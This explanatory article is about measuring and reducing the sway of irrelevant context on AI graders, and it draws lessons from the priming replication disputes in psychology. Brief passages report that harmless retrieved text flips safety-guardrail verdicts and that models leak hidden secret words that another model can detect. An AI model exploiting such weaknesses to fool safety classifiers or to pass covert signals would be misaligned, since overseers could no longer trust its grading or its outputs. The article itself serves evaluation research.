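# Irrelevant context in the prompts of AI graders: how to measure it, audit it and reduce it

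## What AI graders do and how irrelevant context reaches them

An AI grader is a model that evaluates text. Companies and researchers use graders to score answers, to supply the reward signal that trains other models, and to flag unsafe messages, mostly because graders are far cheaper and faster than human reviewers. A grader's prompt usually contains more than the text to be graded. It may also include an author's name, a score from an earlier round or a document that a search tool fetched. Such material is irrelevant context if it should not change the verdict under the stated grading rule. If it changes the verdict anyway, that change is called leakage. A test for leakage adds, removes or swaps one piece of irrelevant context, called the cue, and compares the verdicts.

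### Three kinds of grader

An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to evaluate something. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes three common formats. In pointwise scoring, the judge receives one answer and returns a number. In pairwise comparison, it receives two answers and returns the better one. In reference-guided scoring, it also receives a reference answer to compare with. Most judges write a short explanation before the verdict. A cheaper variant, the typed decision model, skips the explanation and returns only a probability for each allowed verdict. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) gave eight of these models and seven LLM judges the same tests, and found that a typical LLM judge of 2026 cost 37 times as much per judgment.

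A reward model scores an answer based on preferences learned from people or other AI systems. It is typically a language model that outputs a single score instead of text, though some newer ones do write text. The reward model in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) receives a conversation, a new request and two candidate answers. It describes each answer's strengths and weaknesses, then gives each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 and ranks the pair on a scale from 1 (the first is far better) to 6 (the second is far better).

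A safety classifier, or guardrail, labels text safe or unsafe. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes input guardrails, which receive only the user's request, from output guardrails, which receive both the request and the response. Some guardrails return more than one label. WildGuard, which *TRACE* (2026) describes, returns separate labels for whether the request is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal.

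Much of the progress the field reports is measured by these verdicts. When *RubricArmor* (2026) compared training methods on AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, two widely used benchmarks, GPT-4.1 was the judge, so each score summarised one model's judgments of another model's answers. In training, the verdict can itself be the target. *Autorubric* (2026) used a Gemini model's rubric score directly as the reward over 50 training steps, for about $12 in judging costs. Developers also use reward models to pick the best of several answers, a use that *RewardBench 2* (2025) measures. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, note that developers of deployed products use judges to hold back releases that score badly and to monitor live systems for policy violations.

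Leakage matters in a benchmark mostly when it changes the winner. A training run uses the score, and Lukassen and colleagues point out that a cue can move the score without ever reversing a verdict.

### A grading prompt and its entry points

Lail and Markham reprint the official rating prompt of RewardBench 2. It contains only a request for an impartial evaluation, a list of qualities to consider, a scale from 1 to 10, the query and the answer. Deployed systems tend to add more. The example here condenses the RewardBench 2 prompt and adds blocks of the kinds found in deployed systems and in leakage tests. An asterisk marks each place where irrelevant material can enter.

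```
* SYSTEM PROMPT
  You grade answers for an online tutoring service.
  Give a brief reason, then a score.

  GRADING RULE
  Consider accuracy, relevance, depth and clarity.
  The score is a whole number from 1 to 10.

* WORKED EXAMPLE
  Query: Why is the sky blue?
  Answer: It reflects the sea.
  Score: 2/10

* METADATA
  Author: expert
  Attempt: 2 (revision)
  Earlier score: 4/10

* RETRIEVED DOCUMENT
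  Printed tide tables helped harbour masters plan
  arrivals long before anyone could compute them quickly.

  QUERY
  Why are there two high tides a day?

* ANSWER
  Sadly for lovers of simple stories, the Moon pulls
  harder on the near side of the Earth than on the far
  side, so the oceans bulge on both.
```

The system prompt and the other standing instructions accompany every item, so a stray remark there can affect a whole evaluation, though not every stray remark does. Lukassen and colleagues appended sentences to the instructions of a pairwise comparison. A note about one assistant's taste in pasta biased none of the eight typed decision models, by the study's threshold of at least 5 wrong reactions per 100 prompts beyond chance. A sentence claiming that most people preferred one of the answers biased five of those eight models, but none of the five LLM judges from 2026.

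Metadata is the most obvious way for irrelevant context to reach a grader, because pipelines attach it automatically. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) tested six families of labels on the answers being compared, including the supposed source (human, LLM, expert or unknown) and the author's gender. In its review of earlier work, *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) reports a consistent order of credibility for such source labels, with expert first, then human, then LLM.

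Earlier scores appear in the metadata when a system sends a rejected answer back for revision and then regrades it. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models grade 20 fixed answers on a scale from 0 to 5. One version of the prompt had no metadata. Another labelled the answer a revision and gave an attempt number and an earlier score, which the researchers had drawn at random from below the pass mark of 4. The random score held no information about the answer, yet seven of the eight models gave lower marks on average when it was present. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's marks fell the most, by 0.71 points, and its acceptance rate fell by 22 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B showed no clear change. Because the score always appeared with the revision label and attempt number, the experiment cannot isolate the score's effect.

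A worked example is an awkward case because it can be useful. Lail and Markham added one previously scored example to the RewardBench 2 prompt. Accuracy rose from 71.7% to 73.8% when the example was a poor answer and to 72.4% when it was a good one. An example from an unrelated category helped just as much as one from the same category, so the judge seems to have learned about the scale rather than the task. The gain vanished when they averaged eight scores per answer. These results don't show harm, but they do show that the score given to one answer can affect the score of another.

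Retrieved documents matter most for safety classifiers. When She et al. placed harmless Wikipedia passages beside harmful requests, around 11% of input guardrails' verdicts changed.

Irrelevant context can also come from the answer itself, and editing the rest of the prompt can't remove it, because tone, padding and invented citations are part of the text to be graded. When Lukassen and colleagues used versions of the better answer that GPT-4-Turbo had rewritten in an emotional tone, the accuracy of a typical typed decision model fell from 99% to 42%. Some of that drop may be legitimate, because the rewriting may also have made the better answers less clear, and clarity was what separated them from the worse ones. The LLM judges from 2026 reacted to tone about as strongly, but they were largely unaffected by which answer came first. Swapping the two answers changed at most 6 in 100 of their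 verdicts beyond chance, compared with 37 and 21 for the two judges from 2024.

### Semantic leakage

The word "leakage" comes from research on free text, where the model gives no verdict. In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o the opening "He likes yellow. He works as a" and got back "school bus driver", although liking a colour has no bearing on a person's job. They called this effect semantic leakage, meaning that words in the prompt pull the output towards their own meaning more strongly than ordinary usage would suggest. They likened it to semantic priming in psychology, where an earlier word changes a person's response to a later one.

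To measure it they wrote 109 test prompts by hand, each with a matched control. The control for the yellow prompt would be "He works as a". They ran both versions on 13 models (three from OpenAI and ten from Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 families), sampling repeatedly at several temperatures, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of words. A separate similarity measure then compared the concept, here "yellow", with each of the two outputs:

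```
pair score = 1     if sim(concept, test output) > sim(concept, control output)
pair score = 0     if sim(concept, test output) < sim(concept, control output)
pair score = 0.5   if the two are equal

Leak-Rate  = 100 × the average pair score
```

If the concept has no influence, the test output should be closer to it than the control output about half the time, which gives a Leak-Rate of 50%. All 13 models scored well above that. The rate measures how often the output moves towards the concept, not how far, so a barely perceptible shift counts as much as a large one.

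The Leak-Rate depended heavily on the similarity measure. For the same prompts, GPT-4o's Leak-Rate was 70.4% with SentenceBERT, 76.9% with BERTScore and 85.0% with OpenAI's own embeddings. All three measures turn text into lists of numbers and compare those. GPT-4o leaked more than GPT-3.5 according to SentenceBERT and BERTScore, but slightly less according to OpenAI's embeddings. It would be wrong to say that "GPT-4o leaks 85% of the time", because the baseline is 50%, not zero, and the figure depends on the measure as well as the model.

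Human judges also found the effect. Two annotators who did not know the study's purpose judged which output was closer to the concept, and their answers gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct a leak rate of 66.7%, compared with 71.2% to 77.3% from the automatic measures. This is decent evidence that the effect exists, but weaker evidence of how common it is in ordinary use, because Gonen and colleagues picked prompts that were likely to leak. Many of the control prompts also omit the whole opening sentence, so the two prompts differ in length as well as in the concept.

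### What the follow-up studies added

Smilga (2025), in *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage*, tested whether smaller models leak less, using four Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. They generally did, but leakage did not rise steadily with size. On the original 109 prompts, leakage measured with BERTScore was 69.3% for the smallest model, 83.0% for the 3-billion model and 74.8% for the largest. Measured with SentenceBERT, it was higher for the smallest model (77.5%) than for the 3-billion one (73.9%). The smallest models sometimes scored low because they tended to produce the same continuation whatever colour the prompt mentioned. Low leakage of this kind is a sign that a model ignores its context altogether, in the same way that a grader would look robust if it gave every answer a 7.

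Newer and larger models still have this problem. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave frontier models a secret word, told them not to reveal or hint at it, and asked for a short story. A second copy of the model then had to pick which of two stories was written with a given word. It was right 79% of the time with Llama 4 and 78% with Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 50% for guessing, although the word never appeared in any story. Telling the models to avoid the word's whole theme pushed accuracy below 50% for most of them, because their stories then steered conspicuously away from it. Short jokes showed essentially no leakage. Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secret words, another example of Smilga's stock continuation.

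Models also let a fact about one person influence what they write about another, which suggests that the yellow example is more than a clumsy inference about a man's character from a single fact. *Guilt by Association* (Chen, West and Gonen, 2026) tested nine models on 738 prompts, including "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is" and versions in which both sentences were about the same person. Every model's leak rate stayed above 50% when the names differed, and four of the nine leaked more than when the names matched. In a companion experiment on gender, models guessed that a person was female 14.2% of the time after a neutral sentence, and 34.8% of the time after a sentence in which the person merely walked past a place or activity stereotypically linked to women.

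So a concept can affect the output even when it doesn't belong to the person in question. If the same holds for verdicts, clearly labelling each block of a grading prompt will not be enough to keep a remark about one answer from affecting the score of another. This is an extrapolation, because eight of the nine models were open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, the prompts were a sentence or two long, and none asked for a grade.

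### Why a verdict is different

Whether semantic leakage in free text is a fault depends on what the reader wanted. When asked for a story about a child named Coral, GPT-4o set it by the sea, which many parents would like. Gonen and colleagues say the behaviour is not necessarily good or bad, and Smilga argues that it can make text richer.

A grader does not have this freedom, because the grading rule fixes what may count. Under a rule that covers only accuracy and clarity, the same answer should get the same verdict with and without an author label, and a tester can check that without knowing which verdict is correct. The comparison also needs no similarity measure, because two verdicts either match or don't. This avoids the disagreement that spread GPT-4o's Leak-Rate over 15 points.

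Where correct labels exist, a tester can also count errors. Kapetanovic and colleagues did this with marketing messages that people had sorted into three compliance classes. GPT-4.1 classified 167 of one group of 219 messages correctly when the prompt held no metadata. When the prompt included a deliberately wrong earlier label, GPT-4.1 switched to that label on 17 of those 167 messages (10.2%), and its accuracy over the whole group fell from 76.3% to 68.5%.

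A cue also has fewer ways to affect a verdict than to affect a story. A story involves hundreds of small choices, any of which the cue can influence, whereas a pairwise verdict is a single choice that the cue has to reverse. Lukassen and colleagues found that most cues reversed verdicts mainly in close calls. Of the verdicts that typed decision models gave with a probability below 0.6, 30% reversed, compared with 3% of those above 0.9. Emotional tone and a citation on the better answer were exceptions that also reversed confident verdicts.

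But accuracy alone can hide leakage. In the same experiments, adding an invented citation to the worse answer raised the median typed decision model's accuracy from 66% to 81%, while adding one to the better answer lowered it to 41%, because the models marked down whichever answer carried the citation. If a test had put citations only on worse answers, this bias would have looked like an improvement.

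## What the disputes over priming in psychology showed

A leakage test has the same basic form as a priming experiment in psychology. Priming occurs when an earlier stimulus influences a person's later response without the person intending it. Researchers show one group words that are irrelevant to the next task, show another group neutral words, and compare what the two groups then do. In the 1990s psychologists began to report that a few such words could change how fast people walked, how soon they interrupted a conversation and how well they did in a trivia quiz. Many of the best-known effects shrank or disappeared when other laboratories repeated the experiments. Small samples and selective publication were much of the reason, and both can also distort the results of leakage tests.

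Psychologists usually call a result significant if data at least as extreme as theirs would turn up less than 5% of the time when there is no real effect (p < .05). They often state the size of an effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. By convention, a d of 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. On an IQ test, a d of 0.5 would be about 7.5 points.

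### Old-age words and walking speed

Bargh, Chen and Burrows (1996), in *Automaticity of Social Behavior*, gave 30 students at New York University what looked like a language test. The students made four-word sentences out of 30 sets of five jumbled words. One version contained words that Americans associate with old age, including "Florida", "bingo" and "wrinkle", but none that referred to slowness. The other had neutral words in their place. As each student left, an accomplice with a hidden stopwatch timed the student's walk along 9.75 metres of corridor. Students who had seen the old-age words took 8.28 seconds on average, and the others took 7.30. A second experiment with 30 new students gave almost the same result (8.20 and 7.23 seconds). In a separate check, only one of 19 students noticed that the words had anything to do with old age.

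These effects are very large for such a slight intervention. *Elderly Priming* (2026), a post on the Replicability-Index blog, which is critical of priming research, gives their sizes as d = 1.04 and 0.79.

In *Behavioral Priming* (2012), Doyen, Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment with 120 students in Brussels, twice as many as in the two American experiments combined, and timed them with infrared beams instead of a stopwatch. The primed students took 6.27 seconds and the others 6.39, a difference well within chance and in the opposite direction to the one predicted.

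In their second experiment, Doyen and colleagues also tested the ten students who acted as experimenters. They told half the students to expect primed participants to walk more slowly, and the other half to expect them to walk faster. To reinforce this expectation, each student's first participant was an accomplice who walked as predicted. The students knew who had received the old-age words, and they timed each of the 50 real participants with a stopwatch while the infrared beams also recorded the time.

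| What experimenters expected | Timing method | Old-age words | Neutral words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower walking | Infrared | 6.95 s | 6.52 s |
| Slower walking | Stopwatch | 7.25 s | 6.73 s |
| Faster walking | Infrared | 6.07 s | 6.01 s |
| Faster walking | Stopwatch | 5.80 s | 6.43 s |

When experimenters expected primed participants to walk slowly, the participants did walk more slowly, probably because they picked up something in the experimenters' behaviour. When experimenters expected them to walk fast, the stopwatch times showed a difference but the beams did not, so the expectation had distorted the measurement rather than the walking.

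This doesn't prove that expectations produced the 1996 result. The experiment was small, with 50 people spread over four conditions. The original paper also described a precaution to keep the experimenter from knowing who had been primed, which was to pick sealed packets at random, although Doyen and colleagues wrote that it described none. A glance at a completed test might still have given the answer away, as Doyen and colleagues found in their own laboratory. Bargh replied in 2012 that Belgian students might not link old age with slowness, and that putting an old-age word in all 30 items could have made the theme too obvious. Doyen and colleagues had surveyed 80 people to find suitable words for Belgian students, but their primed participants did pick out a picture of an old person more often than chance when asked what the test had been about. According to *Elderly Priming*, the team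 later ran another study to meet Bargh's objections, and it failed too.

### Hostile words and an ambiguous man

The closest human parallel to a primed grader is an experiment by Srull and Wyer (1979), because its participants read a description and gave a rating on a fixed scale. They first unscrambled short sentences, either 80% or 20% of which described hostile acts such as breaking someone's hand. Then, in what they thought was an unrelated study, they read about a man named Donald who did things that could seem hostile or merely firm, such as insisting that a waitress replace dirty silverware. They rated his traits from 0 to 10. People who had unscrambled mostly hostile sentences rated Donald about 3 points more hostile.

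A gap of 3 points on that scale is very large, and the published statistics may have contained an error. The experiment also divided 96 people among 24 combinations of conditions, which left four people in each. Later studies found smaller effects, and in 2004 DeCoster and Claypool pooled 45 results on priming and impressions of other people and found an average d of 0.35, which seemed a reasonable estimate.

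McCarthy, Skowronski and colleagues then repeated the experiment at 26 laboratories, all using a protocol that Wyer had vetted (*Registered Replication Report*, 2017). The team wrote its analysis code before seeing any data. The main analysis covered 5,610 people from the 22 laboratories that had recruited enough participants. Those who had unscrambled mostly hostile sentences rated the man 0.08 points more hostile on the scale from 0 to 10, or about d = 0.06, roughly a sixth of the pooled estimate. On a second measure, ratings of ambiguous acts such as refusing to let a salesperson in, the difference was also 0.08 points but in the opposite direction.

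The 0.08-point effect on ratings of the man just reached statistical significance, but McCarthy and colleagues calculated that a study would need 4,362 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it again.

Some details had changed since 1979. The original sentences were no longer available, so the lead author wrote and tested new ones. Donald was renamed Ronald so that participants wouldn't think of Donald Trump. A more serious change was that participants worked through a long booklet in a lecture hall instead of in small groups in a laboratory. Wyer had warned beforehand that this could matter.

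McCarthy, Gervais and colleagues (2021) designed *A Multi-Site Collaborative Study of the Hostile Priming Effect* to give the effect its best chance of appearing. Twenty-nine laboratories tested people in quiet rooms, asked whether they had guessed the study's purpose, and removed hostile sentences from the control version. Each laboratory was to run both the standard materials and a version with sentences and a story it had written and tested for its own participants. The standard version gave d = 0.09 and the local versions gave d = 0.06, and neither effect was statistically significant. The same data showed that men are taller than women and that people who call reading a hobby read more books, so the participants were not just answering at random.

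One remaining flaw is that the researchers excluded about a third of participants, mostly under rules set in advance, and excluded more from the hostile group than from the neutral one (38% against 30% with the standard materials). This weakens the random assignment somewhat, but it seems unlikely to have hidden an effect of 0.35 in both versions.

### Seventy close replications

Two famous cases could be unrepresentative. In *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues (2024) searched for all the close replications they could find, which are repeats that change the original method as little as possible. They included only social priming studies, where a stimulus is supposed to change judgments, attitudes or behaviour, not just make a related word come to mind more easily.

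A set of 70 close replications, covering 49 priming findings, had an average of 434 participants (median 126), compared with an average of 63 in the original studies. In 94% of cases, the replication's effect was smaller than the original's, and the average effect size (d) fell from 0.72 to 0.14. Only 12 of the 70 replications (17%) were significant in the original direction, although the original researchers had treated all 49 findings as significant.

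Who ran the replication made an extraordinary difference:

| | Team included an original author | Independent team |
|---|---|---|
| Replications | 18 | 52 |
| Significant in the original direction | 12 | 0 |
| Average d | 0.40 | 0.002 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.23 to 0.58 | −0.03 to 0.03 |

Mac Giolla and colleagues find it hard to believe that the original authors know how to run these experiments and others don't, since more than 160 researchers took part in the independent replications. There are also reasons to doubt the successful replications. Only one of the 12 was preregistered, and their median size was 60 people, compared with 132 for the replications that failed. By a standard power calculation, a study with two groups of 30 should detect a true d of 0.40 about one time in three, yet the original authors succeeded two times in three. Unreported failures would explain that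 excess, but so might real differences between the effects they studied, which varied a good deal.

Priming findings replicated poorly even by the standards of psychology. The Open Science Collaboration (2015), in *Estimating the Reproducibility of Psychological Science*, repeated 100 published psychology studies of many kinds. Of the original studies, 97% had reported significant results, compared with 36% of the repeats. The average effect was about half the original size. Readers should therefore have expected a typical psychology finding of the time to shrink by about that much, before knowing anything about priming.

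### The case for the defence

Defenders of priming can point to a much larger body of evidence than 70 replications. *From Primed Concepts to Action* (Weingarten, Chen and colleagues, 2016) pooled 352 effects from 133 studies in which people saw words linked to an action or goal and then did something measurable. It included unpublished work, but only studies with a neutral or similar control group. The average effect was d = 0.35. *Priming Behavior* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2023) pooled 862 effects from 351 studies, added primes such as religion and money, and found an average of 0.37. Both papers corrected statistically for missing studies and concluded that an effect remained.

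The results in the first of these collections also look like more than noise, because they vary as theories of motivation predict. Priming a goal had a stronger effect on people who valued it. In experiments that manipulated how much the goal mattered, the average d was 0.63 when it mattered more and about zero when it mattered less.

Weingarten and colleagues also make a good statistical argument about the failed replications. The typical study in their collection had 24 people per group. If the true effect is 0.33, a study of that size has a 20% chance of reaching significance, so four out of five honest replications would fail. Even Doyen and colleagues' first experiment, with 120 students, had only a 44% chance.

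Others argue that a replication can copy the procedure faithfully and still fail to recreate the psychological situation. Primes act through associations, which differ between countries and decades, so the same words may not have the same effect on a different population. This criticism applies especially to large multi-site projects, because they use the same materials everywhere and may run sessions in crowded halls. Replicators also choose which findings to repeat, perhaps because a result looked doubtful, so the 35 findings that independent teams repeated are not a random sample of the literature.

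### What publication bias does to the numbers

The trouble with pooling hundreds of studies is that the average can be no better than the selection of studies that goes into it. Journals prefer significant results, and in a small study only a big effect can be significant. For two equal groups, the threshold is approximately:

```
smallest significant d  =  t × √(2 / n)

n = people in each group
t = about 2 (slightly more in small samples)
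```

| People in each group | Smallest significant d | Where the group size comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.75 | Bargh and colleagues' walking experiments |
| 24 | 0.58 | The average study in Weingarten and colleagues |
| 143 | 0.23 | Weingarten and colleagues' minimum for 80% power |
| 4,362 | 0.04 | McCarthy and colleagues' requirement for d = 0.06 |

If the true effect of old-age words had been 0.3, either of the 1996 experiments, with 15 people per group, could have found a statistically significant effect only by overestimating it. When journals publish such overestimates and laboratories leave their other results unpublished, the published average is too high. Adding more studies of the same kind then makes that average look more precise without correcting it.

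There are clear signs that this happened. In Weingarten and colleagues' data, the 255 published effects averaged 0.39 and the 88 unpublished ones averaged 0.10. *Elderly Priming* reports that the preregistered studies in Dai and colleagues' collection averaged 0.02. Dai and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis of money priming that found effects in published and unpublished reports but not in preregistered ones.

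The argument from low power also weakens the case of the people who make it. If a typical study had a 20% chance of success, about 80% of the studies researchers ran should have failed. *Elderly Priming* puts the success rate in the published literature at nearly 90%. Both figures can be right only if most of the failures went unpublished, or if researchers found ways to turn failures into successes. Even the link with motivation is weaker evidence than it looks, because researchers who manipulate the value of a goal usually hope to find that link, and selective reporting would favour it.

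Statistical corrections could in principle fix the estimate, but their accuracy depends on how the selection worked, which nobody knows. A blog post from July 2016, *Hostile priming effects seem to be robust*, applied a p-curve test to 18 published effects of hostile priming. The test relies on the fact that a real effect produces many very small p-values, while results that researchers have nudged into significance tend to bunch just under .05. The post reported strong evidence for a real effect and estimated that the average study had 74% power. That conclusion depended on first excluding studies that primed hostility with heat, alcohol, sex or sport, which showed no such evidence, though excluding them may have been reasonable. Four months after the post, the multi-site replication began collecting the data that put the effect at 0.06.

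Failed replications can also be published without being presented as failures. *Elderly Priming* describes a 1998 paper by Dijksterhuis and colleagues with two experiments that compared old-age words with neutral words, as Bargh and colleagues had. The differences were small and not significant (d = 0.25 and 0.29). The paper's main result was that people who had also made a judgment about the elderly Princess Juliana of the Netherlands walked faster. Later writers could cite the paper as support for priming, although its most direct test had not reproduced the original effect.

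That leaves sensitivity to context, which could reasonably explain any single failure. But if it explained all 52 independent failures, with the right setting bringing the effect out and the wrong one suppressing it, results should have varied between laboratories by more than chance. Instead, sampling error accounted for virtually all the variation among the 52 replications, and the hostility results were similarly uniform across laboratories that used nine languages. Each laboratory's estimate was rough, so modest differences could have gone undetected, but an effect that was large in some settings should have shown up in at least some of the results.

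The large effects that made social priming famous are very probably wrong. For the methods that independent teams repeated, the best estimate of the effect is close to zero. Some primes may still have a small effect on some people. Mac Giolla and colleagues say the burden of proof now lies with advocates of social priming, which seems right.

### Why semantic priming held up

The disputes barely weakened the evidence for one kind of priming. People who have just read the word "doctor" are quicker to confirm that "nurse" is a real word. Pashler, Coburn and Harris (2012), in *Priming of Social Distance?*, call such effects unquestionably robust and note that hundreds of laboratories have reproduced them. A meta-analysis that Dai and colleagues cite found an average effect of d = 0.80 even when the first word appears too briefly for people to notice.

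The claim about word recognition is more modest, since recognising a related word is a much shorter step than walking like an old person. Pashler and colleagues also credit the design. A walking experiment measures each person once, in one condition, so ordinary differences in walking speed can hide the effect of the words. A word-recognition experiment measures each person hundreds of times, with related and unrelated words mixed together. Comparing each person's times in the two conditions cancels out differences in overall reading speed.

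A simple model shows how much this helps. Let P be the variance between people and T the variance between one trial and the next for the same person:

```
Separate groups, n people in each, one trial per person:
    standard error of the difference = √( 2 × (P + T) / n )

Same m people in both conditions, k trials in each:
    standard error of the difference = √( 2 × T / (m × k) )
```

Suppose P is 0.8, T is 0.2 and 60 people take part. With two groups of 30, the standard error is 0.26, so an effect of 0.3 would be hard to tell from chance. If all 60 people do one trial in each condition, the standard error falls to 0.08, and with 20 trials in each it falls to 0.02. The model assumes that the prime affects everyone equally. If the effect varies between people, extra trials cannot make up for testing too few people.

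Many social priming experiments could not easily adopt this design, because a student who is given a second odd language test and then walks down the corridor again may start to wonder why. McCarthy and colleagues, however, suggest measuring the same people repeatedly, with only a brief gap between prime and response, as a better way to look for effects on judgment.

### What carries over to graders

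This difficulty does not arise with an AI grader. The tester can submit the same item with and without the cue, and the grader keeps no memory of the first run unless the tester supplies it, so each item serves as its own control. In the model above, items take the place of people. P is then the difference between good and bad answers, which pairing removes, and T is the randomness between runs of an identical prompt, which reruns reduce.

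This makes low power far easier to fix. The hostility replication needed 26 sites and a year of data collection to test about 7,000 people, whereas 7,000 gradings are an ordinary batch of calls to a model. So there is less excuse for a leakage study to rest on 20 or 30 items. If an effect only just reaches significance in such a small study, the estimate is probably too large even if the effect is real, as with the walking times of 1996.

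Rerunning a grader on the same 20 answers a thousand times, however, does not show how a cue would affect other answers, because a cue may affect some items and not others. Even many verdicts from one grader are weak evidence about other graders, much like results from testing one person thoroughly. The tests of typed decision models and LLM judges showed that a cue can bias several models of one kind without affecting those of another.

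A program sends the prompts to an AI grader, so the experimenter's manner can't affect it as it could a human participant. But the person recording the results can still bias them, as with the stopwatch, when the output needs interpretation, for instance when a grader writes two paragraphs without clearly stating a score. Someone who knows which outputs came from the cued prompt may read them to fit what they expect. The 2021 hostility study dealt with this by giving two outside analysts data in which the conditions were labelled only A and B, and the same method works for AI graders' verdicts.

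Selective reporting is a greater risk in tests of graders than in priming research, because new results come faster. A psychologist who wanted to try another set of words had to recruit another group of students, which took weeks. A tester can change the wording or position of a cue, the temperature or the model and have a new result in minutes. If someone tries 20 cues that have no effect, the chance that at least one comes out significant is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰, if the tests are independent), and a report that mentions only that one will look sound. The Princess Juliana problem is also easier to create, because a tester who finds no overall effect can search for a subset of items, such as hard questions or long answers, in which one appears. Fixing the plan in advance and checking the result under other reasonable choices both help.

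Very large samples have the opposite problem, because almost any difference becomes statistically significant if the tester grades enough items. The 0.08-point rise in Ronald's hostility rating was also significant, but it was too small to matter in practice.

The tests already described found that irrelevant context has clear effects on AI graders, even though people turned out to be less suggestible than psychologists had thought. The old-age words had to influence an unrelated action after the task was over, whereas a cue in a grading prompt is part of the input from which the model computes its verdict. A leakage test resembles the doctor-and-nurse experiments more than the corridor experiment in its timing and its use of paired comparisons. The disputes over social priming are a reason to be cautious about any particular number, especially a large and surprising one from a small test.

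The priming disputes also suggest that outsiders should check measurements of how irrelevant context affects graders. The striking gap between 12 successful replications in 18 and none in 52 appeared only because outsiders repeated the work. An outside team can easily repeat a test of a grader if it has the exact prompts, the items and access to the same version of the model. Unlike Srull and Wyer's sentences, a prompt can be kept word for word.

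## Deciding what a grader should ignore

Whether a cue is irrelevant depends on the grading rule, so two teams can run the same leakage test, get the same numbers and still disagree about the result. *SANE* (Ludwick and Hsiao, 2026) gives two examples. Formatting should not affect a score for faithfulness to a source, but it can properly affect a score for professionalism. Adding detail to a summary should lower its score for concision, but raise its score for coverage if the detail was missing before.

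The size of a change doesn't show whether a grader should ignore it, either. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, point out that changing two words can reverse the correct verdict on a scientific claim, while rewriting a paragraph can leave the verdict unchanged.

### Irrelevance as a condition

A tester can state the requirement as an equation. Let x be everything in the grader's input except the grading rule r, and let T be a change to x, such as adding an author label. A grader that properly ignores irrelevant context satisfies:

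```
E[ score(T(x), r) ]  =  E[ score(x, r) ]

for every input x that the test covers
and every change T that is permitted under rule r

E = the average over repeated runs of the same prompt
```

A change is permitted if it does not alter the correct verdict under the rule, regardless of how the grader reacts.

The condition applies to each input separately. If an author label raises half the scores by a point and lowers the other half by a point, the average for the whole test set doesn't change, but the grader has failed on every item. The equation compares only the average score for each input, so it would still hold if a cue changed a consistent 5 to either 1 or 9 with equal probability. This can't happen with pass/fail verdicts, because the pass rate determines the whole distribution. When there are more than two possible scores, a tester can require the whole distribution to stay the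 same.

Chen and colleagues found it surprisingly hard to list the permitted changes. They had a language model write edits meant to lengthen a scientific sentence without changing its claim. In 67.4% of the first batch of 46, at least two of the three annotators thought the claim had changed. Even padding such as "as is well known" asserts something that the evidence did not show. Three revisions of the model's instructions failed to stop this, but a program that rejected listed phrases cut the figure to 10.9%.

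The annotators still disagreed about another kind of edit, which named a thing more precisely. One annotator thought this changed the claim in 32 of 46 cases, and the other two almost never thought so, because the written instructions had not settled the question. The researchers dropped both kinds of lengthening edit. If they had kept them, they would have counted some reasonable reactions as leakage.

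Testers should settle such questions before the test. Afterwards, a tester who sees that a date label moved the scores can too easily decide that dates matter after all, and a critic can too easily decide that they don't. The record needs to include the rule, the cue, the items and the expected effect on each item's correct verdict.

Software can help draft the list. Ludwick and Hsiao had an AI agent read each grading rule and work out which changes should affect the score. Across five rules, it produced 108 distinct tests that suited the rule being tested. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), which uses a fixed list of tests, produced seven. Chen and colleagues object to letting a model make the final decision about which edits change the correct verdict, because the test would then only compare one model's opinion with another's. Their objection seems right for the cases that determine the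 result, even if a model drafts the list.

### Three hard cases

Each of these cues is relevant under one sensible rule and irrelevant under another.

| Cue | A rule under which it counts | A rule under which it does not |
|---|---|---|
| "Written: March 2023", on a factual answer | Mark the answer correct if it was true when written. | Mark the answer correct if it matches the reference answer. |
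| "Author: cardiologist" | Rate how far a patient could rely on this advice without checking it. | Rate the accuracy and clarity of the text. |
| "First reviewer's score: 4/10" | Uphold the first score unless it is clearly wrong. | Give an independent second opinion. |

Suppose someone asks who the British prime minister is, and the answer is Rishi Sunak. Under the "true when written" rule, that answer is correct if dated March 2023 and wrong if dated March 2025. But the date should make no difference to an answer about the boiling point of water. The same rule can therefore allow a change of date to affect the score on one question but not on another, so the tester has to sort the questions first. Many real rules just require the answer to be correct, without specifying when. If a date label changes the scores under a rule like that, the tester has found a gap in the rule and can't yet conclude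 that the grader is at fault.

It is harder to decide whether a grader should ignore a label stating the writer's expertise, because the label may be informative. Cardiologists are right about hearts more often than most people, so a grader that can't check a medical claim might make fewer mistakes if it gave the label some weight. Forensic science has the same difficulty. In *Ensuring That Forensic Analysis Is Based Upon Task-Relevant Information*, the US National Commission on Forensic Science takes the position that examiners should rely solely on task-relevant information. A blog post, *More on Task Relevance in Forensic Tests* (2015), raises the objection that the excluded information might make the examiner's conclusions more accurate. Similarly, statisticians often accept a biased estimate because it tends to be closer to the truth.

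A score that includes the author's reputation no longer measures the text alone. A hospital that later weighed the score alongside the author's qualifications would count those qualifications twice. A careless answer from a cardiologist would also get credit for care it doesn't show. So a cue isn't relevant just because it makes scores more accurate on average. If developers want credentials to count, they can put that in the rule.

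With an earlier reviewer's score, the answer depends on what the second score is for. If the plan is to average the two, the gain comes from the second reviewer making different mistakes:

```
variance of the average error  =  V × (1 + c) / 2

V = variance of each reviewer's error
c = correlation between the two reviewers' errors
```

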